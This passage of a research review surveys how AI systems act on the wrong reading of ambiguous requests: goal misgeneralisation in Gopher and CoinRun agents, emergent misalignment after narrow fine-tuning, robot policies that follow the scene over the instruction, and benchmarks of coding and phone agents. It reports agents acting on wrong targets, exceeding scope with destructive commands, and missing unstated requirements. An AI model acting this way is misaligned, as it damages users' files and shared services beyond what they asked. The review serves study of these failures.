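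A user might want the less usual feature, so Si and colleagues tried four remedies. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "long" and "short", added an instruction that described the feature, added an explanation to each example, or replaced half the examples with ones that only the intended feature could explain. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then followed the intended feature.

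| Intended feature (usual feature) | No remedy | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation (sentiment) | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| Length (sentiment) | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Capital letters (sentiment) | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Film or restaurant review (sentiment) | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
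| Shared words (logical relation) | 39.2% | 36.1% | 35.4% | 42.3% | 51.9% |
| Religion mentioned (toxicity) | 58.0% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 94.3% | 78.2% |

The model's preference for sentiment over punctuation was hard to change. Even when the instruction said to go by the final punctuation mark, the model did so for only about 15% of reviews. Explanations seem to have worked better, but a model that answered at random would score 50%, so they may have weakened the preference for sentiment without getting the model to use punctuation.

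The strength of the model's default doesn't fully explain how well the remedies work. The model also strongly preferred sentiment to the type of review, yet three of the four remedies almost completely reversed that preference. When the intended feature was word overlap, the default was much weaker, but no remedy got the model far above 50%. Si and colleagues think that features such as word overlap are harder for models to recognise. If so, the intended task may barely be among the model's candidates.

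The effect of the remedies also depended on the model. On average across all the less usual features, instructions raised text-davinci-002's use of the intended feature by 24.2 percentage points but lowered davinci's by 2.4.

### When a default helps

A default is useful when it matches what most people mean. Suppose 95% of people who give a model these tied review examples want it to sort by sentiment and 5% want it to sort by punctuation. On reviews where the two disagree, a model that follows sentiment 99.1% of the time will be right about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that picks one of the two features at random. If the model can't ask or get more evidence, it does best by always choosing sentiment.

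The errors fall almost entirely on people who want the model to go by punctuation, and they should be able to correct it with a few good examples. Even starting from odds of 19 to 1 against punctuation, a Bayesian predictor would consider it the more likely task after three disambiguating examples that each favoured it by a factor of 4. Text-davinci-002 saw eight disambiguating examples and still followed punctuation only 2% of the time. The model's default was reasonable, but it gave far too little weight to the evidence against that default.

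These users may also be slow to notice the problem. If most enthusiastic reviews end with an exclamation mark, the two tasks usually give the same answer, so a quick check of the output will find few mistakes.

A default can also harm users with ordinary requests if people and models find different things obvious. Someone who gives examples with negation in mind may expect the pattern to be clear, as it apparently was to the people who took the AmbiBench test, but the models in that test did not favor that reading. Some evidence suggests that people and models often agree, however. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) found that language models predicted how people infer logical rules at least as well as the best Bayesian models of the same task.

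### Ties in the training data

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a similar ambiguity in an arithmetic task. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6 by first asking the user for the value of each letter. All ten examples in the prompt had exactly two unknown letters, so they fit both the intended task of asking for whatever is missing and then answering, and the task of always asking at least one question before answering.

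Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked needless questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. The prompt said that the computer gives the answer once all the values are known, which should have ruled out the second task, but Gopher still followed the pattern in the examples.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in the situations it learned from. The same thing can happen when the training data fit several goals equally well. Two versions of a network may do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and the network's inductive biases and chance determine which version training produces. Even entirely correct training feedback can leave the goal underspecified,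 which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity.

A toy example from Shah and colleagues shows how an assistant can choose wrongly when two readings fit the examples equally well. The assistant learns a user's preferences from two bookings. Both times, the user chose the only nonstop flight, which happened to be at night. The true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. But weights of 1, −5 and 2, which favor expensive flights and night flights, explain both choices equally well, because avoiding stops is enough to account for them. The user then has to choose between two nonstop flights, a day flight that costs 5 and a night flight that costs 9. The true weights give scores of −5 and −12, so the user wants the day flight. The other weights give 5 and 11, so an assistant that learned those will book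 the night flight.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

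An agent running right will often hit the coin by accident, so the share of coins it collects is a poor guide to its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.5%. The paper suggests that the agent may have beaten the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own CoinRun agent, its reward hardly changed.

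Varying the coin's position a little during training was enough to steer the agent toward it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. This seems easier than overcoming text-davinci-002's preference for sentiment, but the amounts of evidence are very different. If training used 100,000 levels, as in *CoinRun*, 2% would be 2,000 levels, and the agent learns from them by changing its weights.

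Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow colour rather than shape. The training data fit both goals, so whether this is an error depends on what the designers wanted.

Researchers set up most of these ties deliberately, so they don't show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues found one that nobody had planned. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe its penalties. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

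Language models can also learn more from their training than anyone intended. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow domain, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly more broadly. This may be another case where the examples fit two readings equally well, since bad advice on one subject is consistent with both a narrow habit and a generally harmful character.

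### What newer models do

The language models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated AmbiBench or the tests by Si and colleagues on current reasoning models. Some newer benchmarks put the ambiguity in the request instead. *Ambig-DS*, for instance, contains data-science tasks that leave unclear what the agent should predict or how its predictions will be scored.

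The closest successors use puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 of these puzzles to three reasoning models and also asked for the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6%, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of people's rules.

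In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid. It is strange for someone looking at colours, but the models received the grids as numbers that stood for colours. The human participants saw pictures, so part of the difference may come from the format.

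*A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning, treats the simplest rule that fits the examples as correct. But "second smallest" is a simple rule for a list of numbers and a very complicated one for a picture, so a model and a user can both prefer simple rules and still choose different ones.

A wrong rule can go unnoticed if the test has only one or two inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore created 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test inputs each. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate open-weight model they tested, got 63.5% of the test grids right on average, but no model solved all ten inputs for more than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures may come from rules that agree with the intended one on most inputs, and others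 from mistakes in applying the right rule, but the scores don't distinguish between them.

Disambiguating examples do help newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports tests in which two models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, had to infer a relation such as that between a country and a sport. Both were more accurate when the examples identified the relation than when they were ambiguous, and the gap generally grew with more examples. These results don't show whether such examples could overcome a default as strong as text-davinci-002's preference for sentiment.

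It is also unclear how closely models' default readings match people's. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 language models. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the human data were reliable enough for a model to explain about 93%. These experiments cover many kinds of commonsense judgment, so they are only indirect evidence about ambiguous examples. Wu and colleagues also found that a model's answers varied little when they repeated a question. The rules that Beger and colleagues collected were less stable, and all three runs produced the same category of rule in only about 55% of cases. When a model answers consistently but people are divided, it gives the same reading even to people who meant something else.

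## Why do robots sometimes follow the scene instead of the instruction?

Text-davinci-002 often kept to its default reading of the examples even when an instruction named a different feature. Robots can make a similar mistake in a familiar scene by doing the task it suggests instead of the one in the instruction. Most of the evidence concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, robot policies that map camera images and a verbal instruction to movements.

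Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text. Many add an action expert, a separate network that turns the vision-language model's internal representations into movements. They then train the system to imitate demonstrations, each of which, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes, contains camera images, a sequence of robot actions and an instruction stating the goal. The system learns to predict the actions from the current image and the instruction.

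Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *LangForce* that people usually record the demonstrations used to train robots by repeating one task in the same scene. For example, when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always to open it. Gato's prompts addressed the opposite problem, where a picture of three blocks could fit several tasks.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *APT* that each demonstration also pairs many images and actions with a single instruction, so the data vary much less in language than in images. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that this also makes it hard for VLA models to follow directions about how to perform a task. The robot's actions change throughout a demonstration, while the instruction usually states only the goal.

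### What the instruction can add

Lian and colleagues express the problem as a bound:

I(instruction; action | image) = H(instruction | image) − H(instruction | image, action) ≤ H(instruction | image)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The left side is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the instruction reduces your uncertainty about the action once you have seen the image. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also how much knowing the action reduces your uncertainty about the instruction. That reduction can't exceed the uncertainty you had about the instruction to begin with, which gives the bound.

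If a scene's demonstrations are split evenly among ten tasks, the instruction can add at most 3.3 bits of information about the action. If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations and another for 5%, the limit is 0.29 bits. If each scene has only one task, the limit is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses it. Training then does little to teach the policy to use the instruction.

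When two policies fit the data equally well, the network's design and earlier training can favour the one that uses the instruction. Lian and colleagues say that the bound prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction, but that doesn't follow, because the bound describes only the data.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found large differences of this kind. They trained several models on the same simulated demonstrations of two tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. With the angles swapped, π0 attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction in 99% of runs. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did this, although it completed the requested task only 10% of the time.

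The bound is also only an upper limit, so varied tasks don't guarantee that a model will use the instruction. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a small pilot with a physical robot and six tasks that all began with the same arrangement of four objects. The image didn't show which task to do, yet the unmodified policy made the same motion for every instruction and never succeeded. A modified version succeeded 50% of the time with familiar wording and 40% with paraphrases. The original policy had failed to tell the tasks apart using features from the vision-language model, which stayed frozen during training.

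### Policies without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images alone to find out how much of the task it could infer from the scene. They tested it on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and compared it with the same kind of policy trained on both images and instructions.

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
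| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has one task. In Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one at random and performing it well. Results on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, resembled those on the first three suites, with 44.7% success without instructions and 47.8% with them.

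Scenes in recordings from physical robots seem to reveal less about the task. On two large collections of such recordings, the policy without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full policy. The error was over 60% higher without instructions, so the instructions helped the full policy predict actions, although Lian and colleagues call the two errors comparable.

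Policies trained without instructions can't show how a normally trained policy uses them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the instructions from trained models at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence. Its predecessor, π0, fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, none of the three models scored much above 10%.

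An empty instruction is unfamiliar to these models, which may explain some of the failures. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts at the Object suite with an empty instruction, even though the scene identifies the task. A better test is to keep the familiar scene and ask for a different task.

### When the scene and the instruction disagree

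Fang and colleagues tested robot models on LIBERO-CF, which has 50 simulated tasks with new but feasible instructions in scenes from the LIBERO benchmark. π0.5 completed the requested task 13.2% of the time and the scene's original task 60.9% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT did so 0.4% and 78.6% of the time, respectively. Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so low success alone could reflect a lack of skill. But the models often performed the original task competently instead of the requested one, which is goal misidentification.

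Fang and colleagues describe the choice with Bayes' rule:

P(action | image, instruction) ∝ P(action | image) × P(instruction | image, action)

The first factor on the right is a prior that comes from the scene. If the scene favours the old task by 99 to 1, the instruction has to favour the new task by more than 99 to 1 to make it the more likely one. A clear instruction to pick up a different object should easily do that, so the models' behaviour suggests that they give the instruction too little weight.

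Removing the original task's object from the scene, which should weaken this prior, made the models more accurate. With the same instructions, average success on one group of new tasks rose from 20.0% to 40.0%.

Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 simulated trials (96.7%). With the normal instruction, it did the task in 26 of 30 (86.7%). The difference is only three trials, so the negation had no apparent effect.

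The network's internal activity did reflect the change in instruction. Grant and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to identify the category of prompt, such as a normal instruction, a negated one or none at all. The probe was over 99% accurate on the late layers of every language-capable model they studied. This doesn't show that the network understood the negation, since a probe could succeed by detecting the words "do not".

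The negation test also can't show whether the model was following the scene. An instruction not to pick up the soup still mentions the soup, so a policy that uses the object's name to recall a familiar movement would make the same mistake.

### Following the scene or recalling a place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in simulation in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up soup in one scene and butter in another. The researchers then ask for the butter in the soup scene, where it is in a different place than it was in the butter scene. A robot that follows the scene will go to the soup. One that uses the instruction to recall a place will go to where the butter was in the butter scene. Only a robot that connects the word to the current image will go to the butter.

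The table shows where the gripper first closed, as a share of 100 or 200 attempts per model. The remaining attempts ended elsewhere.

| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

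So the π models did use the instruction, even though it can mostly be predicted from the scene in LIBERO. But they used it to choose a location from training rather than an object in view. A test that measures only whether the robot moves differently when the instruction changes would wrongly count this as understanding.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar error with a red and a blue object. In training, the red one was at the bottom. When the two swapped places, GR00T-N1.6 reached for the right object only 5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model that ignored the colour word would not be wrong so consistently, so GR00T-N1.6 had apparently learned that "red" means "move down".

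Zhang and colleagues also swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, and kept the instruction the same. Five of the models almost always went to the requested object's old position, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. π0.5 may have sometimes succeeded because its attention from an object's name to the image moved with the object, which did not happen in π0 or π0-FAST.

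The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. The parts of the network that generate movements can use the instruction directly, or they can use the output of the parts that process the image, which combine the image with the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately. Under a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

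This is strong evidence that π0.5 can locate the object and that the direct route often overrides that information. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. When objects stay where they were in training, locating an object and remembering its place produce the same movement, so a standard test can't distinguish them.

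Grant and colleagues found that a physical robot's movements can also depend on remembered places. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it into the action expert while the robot was instructed to do another. The arm performed the recorded task in all 26 trials when they transferred activity one way between the two tasks, and in 18 of 26 trials the other way. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. The policy did find the moved object without this intervention, so the experiment shows what the inserted activity represents, but not how often the robot makes this mistake by itself.

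### Changing how the policy learns

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, rewards actions that help explain the instruction. For each action, the added reward is:

log P(instruction | image, action) − log P(instruction | image)

Suppose the instruction "put the bowl on the stove" has a probability of 0.1 given the image alone, and 0.9 once the robot is seen carrying the bowl towards the stove. The action earns a high reward because it makes the instruction nine times as probable. If the probability is already 0.99 given the image alone, no action can raise it much, so no action can earn a high reward.

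On average, this reward equals the mutual information, so the same bound applies to it. LangForce can strengthen the use of language when the scene leaves the task unclear, but it can't supply information missing from the training data. In practice, it approximates the probabilities with a two-branch network, in which one branch generates actions without access to the instruction. Only the branch with the instruction runs after training, so the comparison adds no computation when the robot is in use.

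In SimplerEnv, a simulated test for policies trained on recordings from physical robots, LangForce averaged 66.5% success, compared with 55.2% for the policy it builds on. Adding LangForce's extra tokens without the new reward gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came with the reward. On a physical arm that had to pick out one of four vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the original policy in 71.

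Depending more on language can make a robot worse at handling moved objects. Xu and colleagues compared LangForce with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes either the requested object or the objects' positions. In the Spatial suite, when the requests changed, LangForce succeeded 48% of the time and π0.5 only 1%. But in the Goal suite, when the objects moved and the instructions stayed the same, LangForce succeeded 4% of the time and π0.5 38%. They suggest that LangForce may rely so much on language that it neglects visual information about where things are.

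Gerigk and colleagues instead make the scene less useful for inferring the task. Their method, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to predict the task from the visual features while training the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. In the simulated test with swapped camera angles, it raised π0's success from 0% to 48% and eliminated attempts at the wrong task. For π0.5, the model from one of three training runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and average success with the original angles fell from 66% to 45%.

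Another test of task scrubbing used a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. In training, the cup's colour and the background both indicated the correct side. When these cues pointed to the wrong side, task scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success rate from 47.5% to 92.5%, and that of a variant with an older vision-language model from 0% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single training run. All the experiments used just two tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work with hundreds.

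The name "scrubbing" is slightly misleading, because new probes could still identify the task from the visual features after training. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction a more dependable signal for the rest of the network.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, APT, first trains the action expert to move without any language, while the vision-language model stays frozen. It then adds instructions and trains the two together. They argue that without this first stage, a randomly initialised action expert quickly learns to rely on the scene and sends harmful training signals back into the vision-language model, damaging its ability to understand language.

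In their simulated LIBERO-PRO tests, the best version of APT averaged 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5. On a physical arm, it succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with unfamiliar objects, compared with 36 for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues' simulations were less favourable to APT. Across three LIBERO-PRO suites, it scored 30.9% with new requests, compared with 29.6% for π0.5. With moved objects, it scored 18.8%, compared with 31.7% for π0.5. The two teams obtained very different scores for π0.5 with new requests, so their test settings or model versions probably differed.

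### Adjusting a finished policy

Fang and colleagues' method, counterfactual action guidance, needs no change to the original model. It compares the movement the policy would make with the instruction to the movement it would make without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided action = action without instruction + ω × (action with instruction − action without instruction)

Suppose the robot would move 4 cm left without the instruction and 2 cm left with it. At ω = 1.5, it moves only 1 cm left. With a separately trained vision-only policy as the comparison, this adjustment raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. On physical robots, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

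This can backfire when the instruction itself triggers a memorized location. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests, a can of soup had been moved and butter stood in its old place. π0.5 grasped the soup first 21 times out of 50, but only 5 times out of 50 when using a version of the method without the separate policy. Most of the other first grasps with that version were of the butter.

Zhang and colleagues therefore amplify the route through the image and suppress the direct one. When objects in the Object suite were moved, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its success rate on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method works only if the model can already locate the object. It didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name hardly directed π0.5's attention to the right bottle. The researchers have tested the method only in simulation.

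### More than one task per scene

Lian and colleagues see data that pairs one scene with several tasks as the fundamental solution, but recording new demonstrations is expensive. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates such data from existing recordings. For example, if a recording shows a robot driving straight down a walkway, a vision-language model might produce the alternative instruction "turn right at the orange table" and translate it into a simple command such as "turn right". A separate policy that follows simple commands then generates the movement.

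The same image now goes with several instructions and movements, so the model can't predict the right movement without using the instruction. If three simple commands are equally likely at some point and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the instruction gives at least 1.6 bits of information about the movement. But the added movements are short, because there are no camera images of the paths the robot didn't take.

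Glossop and colleagues tested 27 navigation instructions on a physical robot in three environments. Training with the added data improved success by 27% over training without it, presumably in percentage points, since they also describe the gain as a doubling. They also report a 27% improvement for a robot arm choosing among several objects. Broader training may have similar benefits. Gerigk and colleagues cite π0.7, a 2026 successor to π0.5, as a larger system that generalises better partly because of broader data, but they did not test it.

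A robot should still consider what the scene suggests. If someone says "put that away" in a kitchen with one dirty plate on the table, the scene is the best evidence of what they mean. The benchmarks above mostly use instructions that clearly state the goal, so a remedy could make a robot worse at handling vague instructions without lowering its scores. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, concludes that researchers have validated current VLA models only on narrow sets of instructions, and that these models can't reliably detect ambiguous or contradictory commands.

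## How often do agents act on the wrong reading?

How often agents act on the wrong reading depends on what people ask for, whether the agent may act without permission, and what counts as wrong, so no single rate covers every case. For example, the robot model π0.5 usually did the wrong task on LIBERO-CF, but that benchmark contains only requests that conflict with the scene. A robot in someone's kitchen would probably get far fewer such requests.

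Much of the 2026 evidence concerns software agents, which can delete files or change a live service in seconds. Benchmarks measure how often these agents go wrong on requests chosen by researchers. News reports cover real damage, but they can't show how often it happens because nobody counts the requests that went well.

### Acting on the wrong object

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests this problem with UnderSpecBench, an unusually tightly controlled benchmark. It has 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting stale branches, silencing an alert or restarting a service. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. One source was GitLab's accidental deletion in 2017 of the live database its customers relied on.

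For each task, they wrote a fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others from it by varying three things:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a clear statement of the action to wording with little context.
- **Target** has four levels, from a complete and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Reach** has two levels. The action affects either a contained area or a shared one, where a mistake would spread to other people and be hard to undo.

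This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. All 32 versions have the same environment and correct action, so differences in an agent's behaviour should come from the wording.

The agents worked in isolated containers, with real tools where possible and imitations of the heavier ones. A program then compared the environment before and after each run and checked which commands the agent had used. A run was a safe success only if the agent took the intended action on the intended target and did nothing else. An agent overstepped if it acted on a wrong target or did more than the task required, for instance by using a needlessly destructive command.

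| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
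| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The violation rate was 27.0–46.3% across all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher rate, 55.8–67.8%, because it excludes runs in which the agent didn't act.

Which agent looks safest also depends on whether overstepping is measured over all runs or only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped most often over all runs because it acted so often. Among the runs in which agents acted, it did as well as Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, but Claude Code avoided many of the hardest prompts. Claude Code acted on 65.3% of the prompts with the clearest targets and 36.4% of those with the vaguest, while DeepSeek-v4 acted on more than 80% of both. Claude Code's users were safer mainly because it stopped more often, and it may have been less accurate than DeepSeek-v4 on equally hard prompts.

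The next table combines the five configurations. Each entry gives two figures, first for the clearest or most contained wording, then for the vaguest or furthest-reaching wording. The last three columns include only runs in which the agent acted.

| What changed | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
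| Intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Reach | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

The 8.6% is a poor measure of how well agents infer what people mean, because an agent that guesses among several matching objects will often be wrong however well it reasons. Agents still acted in 59.5% of these runs, which is more worrying. Multiplying the columns shows that runs with a wrong target rose from about 7% to about 45% of all runs.

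The results for reach point to a problem with decisions rather than inference. An agent that weighed the harm a mistake could cause would act less often when the damage could be large and permanent, but these agents acted almost as often, and outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. The test had two levels of reach that differed only in wording, so a stronger warning might have had more effect. Still, the effect was small in all five configurations.

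Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but they didn't consistently ask more as the intent became vaguer or the reach greater. The paper suggests this is because an unclear target leads to an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, while a vague intent gives the agent nothing so specific to ask about.

How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the kind of task. They did so in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar work, compared with 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Even a correct-looking change to infrastructure or monitoring often affects more than the object the user named, because it goes through a shared mechanism such as a quota or an alerting rule.

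### From a benchmark to everyday use

UnderSpecBench gives all 32 versions of a task equal weight, which is useful for comparing them but probably doesn't match how people write. If users named the target exactly 90% of the time and used the vaguest wording the other 10%, then at the rates above, agents would act on a wrong target in about 11% of all runs. If users chose the two kinds of wording equally often, the same agents would do so in about 26% of runs.

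The researchers also switched off confirmation, so the agent acted without asking for approval. Many people use agents that ask permission before each risky command. This may protect them less than it seems to, since the paper cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. But the high approval rate may partly mean that most proposed commands are fine.

Four of the five configurations use small models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini. Stronger models may do better, but this experiment can't show by how much. Each task also has only one accepted solution, so the program may have marked some defensible alternatives as failures.

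### Requirements that go without saying

An agent can find the right object and still miss something the user took for granted. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested this in *Implicit Intelligence* with 205 scenarios based on actions available on an iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two people can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The audio is set to stereo and skewed to the right, so the agent should switch to mono and centre the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to make sure it is playing at the end.

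A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulated the phone by following written rules that the agent couldn't see. The agent could inspect settings and take up to 50 steps, but couldn't ask the user anything. Each scenario usually had three to five criteria, and the agent had to meet all of them to pass.

| Model | All scenarios | Scenarios with catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% |
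| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 30.4% |

The scenarios in the last column involve actions the user can't undo, and the best model failed half of them. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep active projects and files with no backup.

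We can't infer from these scores how often the models fail on ordinary phones. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a model repeatedly revise the draft scenarios to make frontier models fail, and kept a scenario only if at least one such model failed it and at least one passed. The scoring is also strict, because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a scenario. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario. If an agent had a 72.7% chance of meeting each of four criteria, independently, it would pass only 28% of scenarios.

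Some agents understand the request but carry it out badly, for example by forgetting to restart the podcast. But when Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs, one common pattern was that agents acted without first looking for relevant information, such as calendar conflicts or accessibility settings. These agents could have discovered what the user needed without asking.

The newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5. Extra reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points. Two independent experts checked that the requirements were reasonable, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that people of other ages or cultures may expect different things.

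### Faulty requests

For *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only tasks that at least two of three moderately capable models completed with the original instructions. They then introduced one of four faults into each request and tested seven models, first without letting them ask questions. The table shows the average relative drop in success.

| Fault in the request | Operating systems and databases | Online services |
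|---|---|---|
| Unclear or altered goal | 44% | 18% |
| False assumption | 41% | 34% |
| Missing or unreliable details | 50% | 20% |
| Ambiguous wording | 46% | 13% |

Drops here are relative, so a 50% drop means that the success rate halved. For example, faulty details cut DeepSeek-v3.2's success rate on tasks with operating systems and databases from 84.8% to 46.3%, a 45% drop. Huang and colleagues and *LHAW* also found that agents do worse when requests leave things out.

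But the size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers damaged the requests. Bao and colleagues describe some of their changes as altering the user's goal or replacing specific values. If a request contains the wrong value, an agent that can't ask may have no way to find the right one, so its failure is weak evidence about its judgement. Some results for online services are also odd. Qwen3's success rose from 68.6% to 75.3% when the wording became ambiguous, presumably by chance or as a side effect of the rewriting.

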